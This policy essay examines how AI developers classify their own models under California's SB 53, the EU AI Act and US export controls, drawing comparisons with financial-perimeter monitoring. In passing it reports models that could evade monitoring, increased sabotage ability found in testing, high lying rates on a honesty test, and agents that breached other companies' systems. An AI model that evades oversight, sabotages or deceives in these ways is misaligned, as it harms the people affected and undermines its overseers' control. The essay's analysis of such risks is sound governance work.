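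The risk description in the column beside it does mention another condition, long-range autonomy. It warns that a model with these skills "in conjunction with" such autonomy could get around OpenAI's restrictions and monitoring. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI argued that the safeguards are necessary only when a model has both abilities. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI called the existing wording "ambiguous" and promised to make this meaning clearer in future versions.

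OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, because a model that can hack but cannot work alone for long is less likely to escape control. But most readers would look for conditions in the list of requirements, which contains none. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post written ten months before the dispute, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers this kind of safeguard. Either side could cite another table in the framework, because it requires a report on misalignment safeguards for a model with High capabilities in any category, but the requirement appears in the row on long-range autonomy.

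Under OpenAI's interpretation, the rule works like the 1970 definition of a bank and does not cover a model that lacks either of the two elements.

### How OpenAI judged autonomy

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which gives a model tasks to complete through a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this autonomy in the proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed the result.

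Other results in the card were mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios on which Irregular, a security company, tested it. But it completed 12 of 15 scenarios in OpenAI's own simulated networks, compared with eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that this performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers saw it still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours.

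OpenAI also used different standards of proof for cybersecurity and autonomy. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High in cybersecurity, but classified the model as High because it could not rule this out. For autonomy, it had neither clear evidence nor a good test, and it classified the model as lacking the ability. If OpenAI had applied the more cautious cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it might well have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

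The safeguards already in place would probably not have been enough. OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledges in the card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. According to the card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier ones and warned that this could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do.

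### The critics' reply and the outcome so far

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable model had led benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53.

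The attorney general can seek penalties under the law, but the office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which made the allegation, but OpenAI's critics and defenders can agree on that point.

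On 17 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the suit accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. These accusations go beyond one model. The case is less than three weeks old and has not settled what the framework required in February.

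### The second dispute, over the Critical level

The July attack on Hugging Face raised the question of autonomy again, because the models involved had reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). His argument is a good one about the July models, but it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, had the same ability in February.

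Calvin and Johnston also thought that the July models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston saw one possible defence. The threshold refers to zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that nobody has yet reported) "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind. But a model that fails this test still reaches the Critical level if it carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target after receiving only a general goal.

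OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical and said it was conducting a review. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the following month OpenAI decided another model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold and paused some of its internal work on the model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began revising the framework again. The new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work being monitored.

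A company that classifies its own models therefore does not always choose the less burdensome category. But OpenAI chose the more burdensome one only after its models had broken into another company, when the public was watching. In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI again, alleging that it had not published risk assessments it had promised for the Astra releases, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

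### Which promises the law enforces

A developer can also decide which of its documents the law applies to. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a new document explaining how its practices fit the new laws, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. The document keeps the High and Critical definitions for cybersecurity almost word for word, as Tier 2 and Tier 3. But in the section on safety measures, OpenAI promises "appropriate" ones without tying particular safeguards to each tier. OpenAI still uses the older Preparedness Framework, partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

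If the February dispute happened again, OpenAI could therefore argue that the disputed sentence was never a legal duty. Nolan's reports show how unclear this is to outsiders. In February, Nolan described the company's safety commitments as legally binding under California law, but in July called the Preparedness Framework voluntary.

Gallagher reports that Anthropic had earlier split its promises between two documents, publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect and keeping its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The compliance framework defines levels of risk but, according to Gallagher, ties no binding measures to them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original Responsible Scaling Policy, has said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic gave in to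 that pressure unreasonably.

A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Dean Ball still thinks SB 53 is right to let developers decide what to promise, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but wants an independent body to write them, as one does in accounting.

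### Google, xAI and the same model

Two other cases that Gallagher describes depended on what kind of product a company had released. In its safety framework, Google promises a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities" or a material increase in performance. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent.

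Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which Gallagher takes as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model. Even if Deep Think did run on Gemini 3 Pro, that should not have settled whether the existing evaluations applied. The framework's test depends on performance, regardless of whether the model was retrained, and performance on this benchmark had more than doubled.

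xAI's framework ruled out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing this rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model may be more likely when it works as an agent. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49 per cent. Avoidance would produce scores just inside a limit, but a single score could easily be chance.

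### High-risk systems in Europe

Under the EU AI Act, the provider decides whether its system is high-risk, based mainly on the system's intended purpose. Classifying AI agents this way is difficult. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said in April 2026 that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*), and a general-purpose system has no single purpose to classify.

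Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, classification takes into account everything the provider has written about a system. Suppose a company sells an office assistant and states in its terms that customers must not use it for hiring, while its website shows the assistant ranking job applicants. The disclaimer would not keep the assistant out of the high-risk class. If the company removed the example and consistently excluded hiring, the same software could stay out of that class.

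The draft therefore stops providers from relying on one sentence, but they can still influence the result through their documents. The Act had set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for these guidelines, but Gardhouse and colleagues, whose article cites a Council vote of 29 June, still describe them as a draft. Even final guidelines would not bind the courts.

Even providers acting in good faith may find the classification hard. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business uses of AI under the proposed Act. It judged 18 per cent high-risk and 42 per cent not high-risk, and could not decide about the remaining 40 per cent. Legislators have since changed the rules, so these figures are not an estimate for today's systems, but they do suggest that a wrong classification will often be an honest mistake.

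Once the high-risk duties apply, a national authority that doubts a provider's classification can examine the system and order the provider to comply. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules. Until an authority acts, the provider can keep selling the system.

The Act reverses the burden of proof for models above 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that they pose systemic risk unless the provider makes a supported argument that they don't and the Commission accepts it.

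### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines have extra duties if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission designates them. The companies report their own user numbers, and the duties begin four months after the Commission notifies them that they have been designated.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature. This was far above the threshold, but exceeding it did not automatically trigger the extra duties. The Commission said at the time that it was assessing the figures. It also had to consider what sort of service ChatGPT is, because search is only one of its uses and the law has no category for chatbots.

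The online retailer Zalando argued that the Commission should count only those of its 83 million users who had seen offers from outside sellers. Because Zalando could not separate these users from the rest, the EU's General Court ruled in September 2025 that the Commission could count them all. Unlike Zalando, OpenAI had benefited from a gap in the evidence, because there was no good test for autonomy.

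### When the government decides first

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the White House issued an executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security at the start of June 2026. The order called for a voluntary arrangement to let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare.

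On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer them again from 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to the Lawfare analysis, the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

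No legislature had drawn this line, and companies could not easily tell where it was. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, describes the administration as regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". MetLife could defeat its designation by comparing the council's decision with its guidance. An AI company has no published test to compare a decision with, and American law exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary court review that MetLife relied on.

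The government had the models off the market within days, whereas Congress took seven years after the Gulf and Western purchase to change the definition of a bank. But a company cannot easily make its next model safer if it cannot find out why the government stopped the last one.

### Where companies control their own status

| Rule | Who classifies first | Main evidence | Who has to prove what | What happens meanwhile |
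|---|---|---|---|---|
| US definition of a bank, 1970 to 1987 | The company, subject to regulators' approval | Which of the two activities the institution carries on | A regulator has to justify any wider reading | The institution operates |
| US designation of non-bank financial companies | A council of regulators | The company's size, borrowing and links to others | The council has to give adequate reasons | The company remains under supervision |
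| California, SB 53 | The developer | Its own framework and tests | The attorney general has to show a violation | The model stays in use |
| EU, high-risk system | The provider | The purpose given in its documents | An authority has to show that the classification is wrong | The system stays on sale |
| EU, model with systemic risk | The law, through a presumption | Training compute | The provider has to show that its model is an exception | The duties apply |
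| EU, very large online service | The Commission | User numbers from the company | The company may have to show which users not to count | The extra duties wait for a designation |
| US export controls, June 2026 | The Commerce Department | Unspecified | The company has to satisfy the government | The model is off the market |

Companies have the most control under SB 53, because they write the test, carry it out and can change it later. Providers of high-risk systems in Europe have less control because legislators chose the list of sensitive uses, but providers still supply the description that determines whether a system is on it. A numerical trigger leaves less room for argument once the number is known, but it can measure the wrong thing, as the compute thresholds show, and so may miss more of the risk.

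The two-part tests were the easiest to escape, both for banks and, on OpenAI's reading, for AI models. Legislators can make them harder to escape by making either part sufficient, as in OpenAI's Critical threshold, or by requiring a company that claims one part is missing to prove it. The second method would have mattered more in February 2026, because OpenAI would have needed a reliable test of autonomy before it could rely on the model's lack of autonomy.

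Under ARI's proposal, a developer that disagreed with the government about whether a safeguard was adequate would have to stop further development or deployment until they resolved the dispute. Delay would then cost the company money, giving it a reason to clarify its rules before a release. But the halt would also give officials great power over a company that was in the right. For dangers that existing standards do not cover, ARI would therefore let an emergency order take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, which is more than the government had to show in public in June.

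## How can regulators watch activity they do not yet cover?

MetLife could dispute its classification, and OpenAI's critics could dispute that of GPT-5.3-Codex, because everyone knew that the company and the model existed. Regulators know much less about most activity their rules don't cover, because the businesses involved usually have no duty to report it. Financial authorities try to fill this gap by measuring the whole financial system once a year, including the parts that no banking supervisor covers. AI regulators could copy the method, but they would have to collect much of the data for the first time.

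### How the Financial Stability Board counts

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its 15th annual survey of finance outside banks in December 2025. The survey, *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025*, covers 29 jurisdictions with over 90 per cent of the world's economic output. It describes a method that starts with all finance outside banks and then narrows its focus.

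National accounts record what each part of an economy owns and owes, so statisticians can add up the assets of every financial institution that is not a bank, a central bank or a public body. At the end of 2024 these institutions held $256.8 trillion, or 51 per cent of the world's financial assets, while banks held 38 per cent. Non-bank assets grew by 9.4 per cent that year, twice as fast as banks' assets. Rising share prices explain part of this growth, so it does not measure how much business left the banks.

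Most pension funds and insurers do nothing like banking, yet the broad total includes them. In the second step, national authorities pick out the institutions whose involvement in lending could create the same dangers as banks, such as a run by investors or heavy borrowing. The FSB calls the result the narrow measure. It came to $76.3 trillion, and the authorities sorted the institutions in it by what they do.

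| Economic function | Typical institutions | Assets, end of 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling money that investors could withdraw in a run | Money market funds, bond funds | $58.1 trillion | 76.1% |
| Lending with short-term funding | Finance and leasing companies | $6.1 trillion | 8.0% |
| Dealing in markets with short-term funding | Broker-dealers | $4.9 trillion | 6.4% |
| Insuring or guaranteeing credit | Mortgage insurers, financial guarantors | $0.1 trillion | 0.2% |
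| Turning loans into securities | Securitisation vehicles | $5.3 trillion | 7.0% |
| Not allocated | Various | $1.7 trillion | 2.3% |

Because the rows describe functions, a fund with a new name and an unfamiliar legal form still belongs in the first row if its investors can all ask for their money at once. Authorities leave out firms that banking supervisors already cover as part of a banking group, which removes about 61 per cent of broker-dealers' assets. They also classify each institution as if it had no safeguards. The FSB accepts that this method may exaggerate the danger, but the method prevents an institution from being excluded just because it promises to be careful.

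The last step is to measure how fragile the remaining institutions are. For securitisation vehicles, the FSB divides debt-financed assets by total assets. Most jurisdictions reported a ratio above 0.9, so a 10 per cent fall in asset values would wipe out the owners' money. To measure maturity mismatch, the FSB compares debts due within a year with assets due within a year. The median vehicle sector owed $78 for every $100 it was due to receive, which is comfortable, but the ratio in one jurisdiction had risen sharply.

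Links between banks and non-banks can look small as a share of banks' assets but large as a share of non-banks' funding. Banks' claims on non-banks did not exceed 11.3 per cent of the banks' assets in any reporting jurisdiction. But non-bank lenders in India get more than half their funding from banks, so trouble at Indian banks could quickly leave these lenders short of money.

### What the count leaves out

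Private credit is the largest gap the FSB admits. Authorities could identify about $0.5 trillion of it, but commercial estimates range from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Some jurisdictions supplied no figures, and those that did had no standard definition of it. Their records often show that a fund holds a loan but not whether the fund made the loan or bought it from a bank.

Even with perfect records, the narrow measure would exclude most private credit, because private credit funds are not generally exposed to runs. The FSB designed the measure before private credit grew large. A method for monitoring the regulatory perimeter can therefore suffer from proxy drift, just as a rule can.

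The figures on borrowing also leave out positions that investors build with derivatives. Archegos, a firm that managed one family's fortune, used derivative contracts with several banks to make huge bets on the shares of a few companies. Each bank saw little beyond its own contracts. When the shares fell in 2021 and Archegos could not pay, several global banks made large losses. Lending across borders is even harder to trace, because international banking statistics usually record the borrower's country but not whether the borrower is a hedge fund or an insurer.

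The count is also slow. In early December 2026, the latest totals were still for the end of 2024. A survey of AI agents with the same delay would have missed the whole rise of OpenClaw, which did not exist until November 2025.

The perimeter report from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes known gaps at the edge of the regulator's remit and asks for powers to deal with them. Such a list is more useful to legislators than a total in trillions, because each entry identifies a rule that someone could change. California's yearly review of the definitions in SB 53 does something similar for AI, but it covers only the terms of one law. A European list of gaps in AI oversight might include agents that control payment accounts, free skills with no accountable author, and companies that host other people's agents.

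### What the existing AI sources can see

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, is the closest thing to a catalogue of AI agents. It documents the technical and safety features of agents already in use, and Gardhouse and colleagues cite it as a guide to the field. It can show which products exist and what their makers do and don't disclose. But it lists products without weighting them by use, so an agent with ten users counts as much as one with ten million. It will also never include agents that companies build for themselves, such as one a retailer uses to manage its own shelves.

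METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. This helps a regulator anticipate what people may soon delegate to agents. But it measures ability under test conditions, and an agent that can complete a day-long task alone poses little danger if nobody gives it access to anything important.

Model developers have better information about actual use, except where people run downloaded models. They can see from the requests they receive how long agents run, which tools the agents call and how often a person steps in. But they often cannot tell what happened after the model replied. A customer can also split one job among several developers' models, as Archegos split its positions among banks, so that each developer sees only part of it. If each developer published usage figures using its own definition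 of an agent, nobody could reliably add them up, a problem authorities already have with private credit.

Cloud companies know who rents their computers and how much computing each customer uses. This information could help a regulator find a large training run or an unusually big group of agents, but it would reveal little about what the customer was using the computers for. Someone running OpenClaw on a laptop, connected to a commercial model, would not appear as a cloud customer.

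Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. These alerts are useful for raising evidence about models below the compute threshold, since the Commission can respond by designating the model. But because the alerts concern models, they are poorly suited to dangers that come from a scaffold, a permission or a malicious skill.

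Incident reports record real harm, but only after somebody notices it, and OpenAI took 54 days to document its agent's breach of the Medicare portal. The reports also omit how many agents are in use, and no regulator knows whether ten incidents occurred among a thousand agents, which would be alarming, or among a million, which might not be.

Europe's reporting system creates another difficulty, according to Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*. Developers of models with systemic risk report to the AI Office, and providers of high-risk systems will report to national authorities. When agents from two companies cause harm together, each company reports what its own logs contain, so the exchange between the agents may appear in neither report.

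Pooling the logs would help, but failures could still be hard to trace. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task only 53.5 per cent of the time, and the exact step 14.2 per cent of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and remained unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of them.

Testing companies' products one at a time does not solve this either. In another experiment Nugteren describes, a pair of models produced vulnerable software in 43 per cent of cases, compared with under 3 per cent when each worked alone. A regulator with accurate results for both models could therefore still badly underestimate what they can do together. The experiment was about how adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models, so it does not measure how often ordinary agents cause such harm by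 accident.

### A trial count of agents

Suppose a national regulator applied the FSB's method to agents. The numbers here are illustrative. The regulator first needs a unit to count, so it chooses the deployment, which it defines as a scaffold that runs for one owner with one set of permissions. Ten copies of a model that share one retailer's payment account are one deployment. The regulator then combines a survey of businesses and households with figures from model developers, and estimates that the country has a million deployments.

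Next the regulator keeps the deployments that can spend money (60,000), change software that people are using (150,000) or contact people outside the organisation (120,000). The three lists total 330,000 entries, but 45,000 deployments appear on exactly two lists and 5,000 on all three. Removing the 55,000 repeats (45,000 + 2 × 5,000) leaves 275,000 deployments.

Like the FSB, the regulator ignores safeguards at this stage, so it counts the retailer's agent as able to spend money even if a manager has promised to approve each order. It then sets aside 25,000 deployments that another authority already supervises for the same risks, which leaves 250,000.

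| Step | In the FSB's survey | For agents | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | All non-bank financial assets | All deployments | 1,000,000 |
| Narrow by function | Bank-like lending and funding | Spending money, changing software, contacting people | 275,000 |
| Remove what others supervise | Firms inside banking groups | Deployments under equivalent supervision | 250,000 |
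| Measure mismatch | Short-term debts against short-term assets | Time between human checks against time to undo an action | €30,000 at risk for one retailer |
| Measure shared dependence | Links to banks | Reliance on the same model | 100,000 on one model |

The mismatch figure for the retailer's agent is €30,000. The agent places 20 orders a day, worth €250 each, and suppliers accept cancellations for one day. A manager checks the orders once a week, and by then six days of orders, 120 in all, are too old to cancel. If the manager checked every day, the figure would fall almost to zero, although the model, the tools and the spending would be the same.

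If 100,000 of the 250,000 deployments depend on one model, a single flaw in it could affect 40 per cent of them on the same day. The regulator would also want to know which skills and hosting companies many of the deployments share. Nugteren suggests also looking at whether an agent can begin to act long after anybody instructed it, and at how sensitive its tools are.

This method's three functions do not cover an agent that deletes files or gives medical advice, so the regulator should keep an "other" row, as the FSB does, and review the functions each year. A random sample of 500 deployments would be enough to estimate the 27.5 per cent share to within about four percentage points, but the regulator could not easily draw one because nobody has a list of deployments.

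### Registers and identifiers

A register would give regulators a list of AI models or agents. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a separate register for each, because the two registers solve different problems.

The register is meant to give the government a record of which models exist. Developers would disclose each advanced model's size, training computation and data, the tests they had run, and the capabilities and risks they knew of, but they would not have to pass any test. In 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues suggested starting just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose that size because officials' knowledge ended there, not because they thought danger began there. Their threshold would miss small, capable models, as the compute thresholds in existing laws do, though Hadfield expects it to change as officials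 learn more.

China already requires registration of algorithms and chatbots. New York's coming registration duty covers developers, not individual models.

The register of agents is mainly meant to help people find out whom they can sue. If an agent orders goods and nobody pays, the supplier has to find a person or company with a legal address. Business registers solved this problem long ago by recording who receives legal papers on a company's behalf. Hadfield argues that if the law makes users or developers liable for what their agents do, it will also have to tie every agent publicly to an accountable person or business. Private identification schemes could help their members but could not bind outsiders.

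Enforcement would rely on the businesses that deal with a model or agent. They would have to check that it was registered, just as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work. Officials could then stop a dangerous agent from trading by suspending its registration. For models, this might require a check each time a customer's software calls the model.

Such checks would work best for an agent that buys things, because the seller can refuse the order. They would do little about an agent that breaks into a computer, because it would not submit to a check first. An agent that controls an ordinary web browser may also look like a human customer. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 address part of this problem. According to Nugteren, if a provider cannot reliably tell whether its agent will interact with a person, the agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever such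 an interaction is likely.

Identifiers could also help after something goes wrong. If each agent carried one that others could verify, and kept a log of its dealings, investigators could at least establish which agents took part. Nugteren favours pilot projects before writing these tools into law, because the tools are at an early stage.

### Watching without the power to act

Information is of limited use to a regulator that cannot act on it. Pessoa, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls for supervisors to have the data, legal authority and institutional ability to monitor risky activities. The FSB has never had the legal authority, because its decisions are not binding.

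The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a discouraging record of gathering data across countries. In 2015 it recommended a monthly global collection of data on loans secured by securities, including repos, in which a borrower sells a bond and agrees to buy it back. An FSB workplan (2025) reports that the collection began in 2019. By May 2025 only Japan and Mexico were reporting on all of these markets, while Australia and Canada reported only on repos. Technical problems and secrecy laws had delayed the rest.

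The same workplan set a mid-2026 deadline for a report on the data needed to watch hedge funds and others that trade government bonds with borrowed money. That deadline passed. *The Financial Stability Board Is Preparing a Consultation on Measuring Hedge Fund* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the FSB will first ask for public comments, which would push the work into 2027. Hedge funds' borrowing through repos has reached almost $3 trillion. Wood (2026), in *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots*, also blames rules on sharing data. In February, the FSB (2026) was still listing better data among the measures for authorities to consider.

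Results look better where national authorities do have power. In China, trust companies' share of securitisation has fallen since 2017, which the FSB attributes largely to tighter regulation and closer monitoring. By the end of 2024, 72 per cent of the jurisdictions in its survey had fully adopted reforms meant to make those who package loans share the risk, typically by keeping at least 5 per cent of it. Those jurisdictions held over 96 per cent of the securitisation assets. The 2008 crisis, rather than monitoring, prompted the reforms, but the annual figures let officials check how much of the market the reforms cover.

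A count of agents could lead to action in Europe without a new law, because the Commission can add uses to the AI Act's high-risk list. Evidence that thousands of agents could spend their owners' money unchecked would support such a decision. It would help less with an agent that was already causing damage. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional oversight leaves regulators without suitable tools to supervise agents and step in when necessary. An annual survey would not provide those tools, but it could help regulators decide where to use them.

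### Privacy and trade secrets

Watching agents closely also means watching the people whose information they handle. The bookkeeper's agent reads her clients' invoices and emails, so a regulator that demanded its full log would receive private records from people who never chose to use AI. Most of the trial count does not require such records. A developer can report how many agents have payment tools without passing on any messages, and a regulator can wait until a serious incident to ask for full logs.

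Companies also have secrets to protect, so Hadfield would keep disclosures about models inside government, as tax offices do with business accounts. Developers would then be more likely to cooperate, but outside researchers could not check whether the disclosures are accurate. Secrecy can also hinder regulators. The FSB finds that the law often stops financial authorities from sharing data on individual firms, even with other authorities in the same country.

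If public identifiers let every shop see who owned an agent, companies could track a person's purchases across websites. The identifiers could instead work like number plates, which anyone can record but only certain people can trace to an owner. A supplier with an unpaid invoice would then need a quick way to get the owner's name, or the register would not serve the purpose Hadfield designed it for.

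## Would rules attached to companies keep up?

A regulator could count agents to see how much activity lies outside the rules, but legislators would still have to decide what a new rule should apply to. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the main rules to apply to the large companies that develop frontier AI. Such rules would keep up with most changes inside those companies, but much less well with capabilities that customers add or other developers copy.

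### What the term means in finance

Three economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, sort financial rules by what they constrain (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022, *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*). In their scheme, an activity-based rule constrains one activity on its own, and an entity-based rule constrains a combination of activities within one firm.

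A limit on how much anyone may lend against a house is activity-based, because a supervisor can apply it to a mortgage without knowing anything about the lender. A bank's capital requirement is entity-based, because it depends on both how the bank raises money and what it lends. A $100 loan that is acceptable at a bank with plenty of capital can put a bank with little capital in breach.

The choice between activity-based and entity-based rules depends on where a failure starts. An activity-based rule is appropriate when, in the words of *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, "an activity can fail even if the entities performing it do not". For example, a technical fault could stop payments even if every firm involved is solvent, so technical standards for payments make sense. An entity-based rule is appropriate when a firm's failure would make its activities fail too, as when a bank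 collapses and its customers lose their source of credit. A firm's failure here means any disruption to it, including insolvency, that could threaten financial stability.

Borio and colleagues put entity-based rules at the core of financial regulation, because heavy borrowing and funding long loans with short-term money both involve combinations of activities. They also favour using activity-based rules alongside them. Official bodies sometimes confuse the two. The FSB described its plans for investment funds as activity-based, but key rules for funds are entity-based, because they limit borrowing and require liquid assets across a fund's whole balance sheet.

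In AI policy, "entity-based" usually describes what triggers a rule, which can differ from what the rule constrains. Some countries apply their mortgage limits only to banks, so being a bank triggers the rule, but the rule constrains a single activity. Borio and colleagues warn that this leaves room for arbitrage, since another lender can offer the mortgage that the bank may not. California's SB 53 is closer to the reverse, because training a large model triggers it but many of its duties concern how the developer runs itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the company to be the trigger and the duties to mostly concern its conduct.

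### The argument for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan claim that models are too unstable to attach laws to, that much of the risk comes from a developer's other practices, and that companies change more slowly than models.

A law that requires a report on every new model also has to define "new", which is difficult because developers fine-tune models, combine them and build new scaffolds around them. Counting every small adjustment as a new model would require a report each time, but a narrower definition could miss an important change. A company rule could avoid this problem by having the developer report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in anything it trains, stores or deploys. Between reports, the developer would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

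Someone would still have to judge what counts as a large gain, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring capability remains hard. But under their approach, a dispute over that judgment would affect what a company must report, not whether the law applies to it. They also reject using dangerous capabilities as the main trigger, because developers would have a reason not to look for such capabilities if finding one brought them under the law.

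To show that risk comes from other practices too, they imagine a developer that fails to protect the secret of a much better training method, hires a saboteur or quietly abolishes an internal safety check. They also describe two models, a skilled autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Letting the two work together creates a danger that assessing each separately could miss. The configuration error that let Anthropic's models reach real targets in 2026 supports the claim that risk comes from other practices too, because no measurement of the models would have revealed the error.

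Ball and Ramakrishnan support the claim about the pace of change by comparing medicines with banking. Once a pill has left the factory, its manufacturer rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, so regulators can approve it as a product. A mistake inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, which is a reason to supervise the bank continuously. An AI service that hundreds of millions of people use is more like the bank, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it and its developer keeps changing it.

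They estimated in 2025 that only five to ten American firms were developing frontier AI. But they present no data on how quickly these firms' spending changes. If it rises fast, a threshold in dollars will also go out of date. Legislators would at least find this easier to notice, because they can follow company spending more easily than the latest training methods.

### The billion-dollar trigger

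Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. That work must be intended to develop or train models with a wide range of intellectual abilities. They describe the $1 billion figure as illustrative and suggest that a law could count only spending on computing.

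Suppose a developer spends $3 billion a year on such research. In March, its engineers write a scaffold that lets an existing model work for days at a time, and the model's success rate on a hacking test doubles. This change would not trigger a compute threshold. The company rule would have covered the developer since January, and would require it to disclose the decision because of the gain in capability.

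In June the developer gives the agent to its own traders, who use it to make money on financial markets. The developer has not released the agent, so a duty that starts at release would not apply. A company rule could cover this use because the agent is one of the systems the developer deploys. Officials would not first have to show that the developer was using it "extensively", a word that California's and New York's laws use but do not define.

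The trigger achieves none of this unless the law also imposes suitable duties. If a law covered the same company but required only a report on each released model, officials might never hear about the trading agent. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the choice of duties open. A light version would require disclosure, a stricter one might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and the strictest would resemble the constant inspection of nuclear power stations.

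Their wording could also miss some companies that build agents. A company that spent $2 billion on scaffolds for other developers' models, but did no research intended to develop or train a model, would probably not be covered, even though its products might be among the most capable agents on sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) deliberately defines frontier AI to include systems as well as models, and legislators could do the same when they define which spending counts.

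### Splitting the company

A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold of $1 billion a year by splitting into smaller companies. For example, a developer that spends $1.8 billion a year could split into three companies that spend $600 million each.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with such manoeuvres before. Courts can "pierce the veil" and hold a company's owners responsible for its debts. Bankruptcy judges can pool the assets and debts of related companies, several businesses can count as one employer under labour law, and bank regulators can look at who controls a firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a split to be obvious, because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier.

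Courts don't always pierce the corporate veil and hold an owner liable for a company's debts. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York taxi owner had spread a fleet across ten companies with two cabs each. In 1966 the state's highest court refused to let an injured pedestrian sue the owner personally on the complaint as first written. It is safer for a statute to add related companies together from the start.

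SB 53 does this for revenue. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on frontier AI, does it for spending too. But the bill's July text defines an affiliate only in terms of control "through an intermediary", which might leave out a subsidiary the developer owns directly. This looks like a drafting slip, though a company near the threshold could try to use it.

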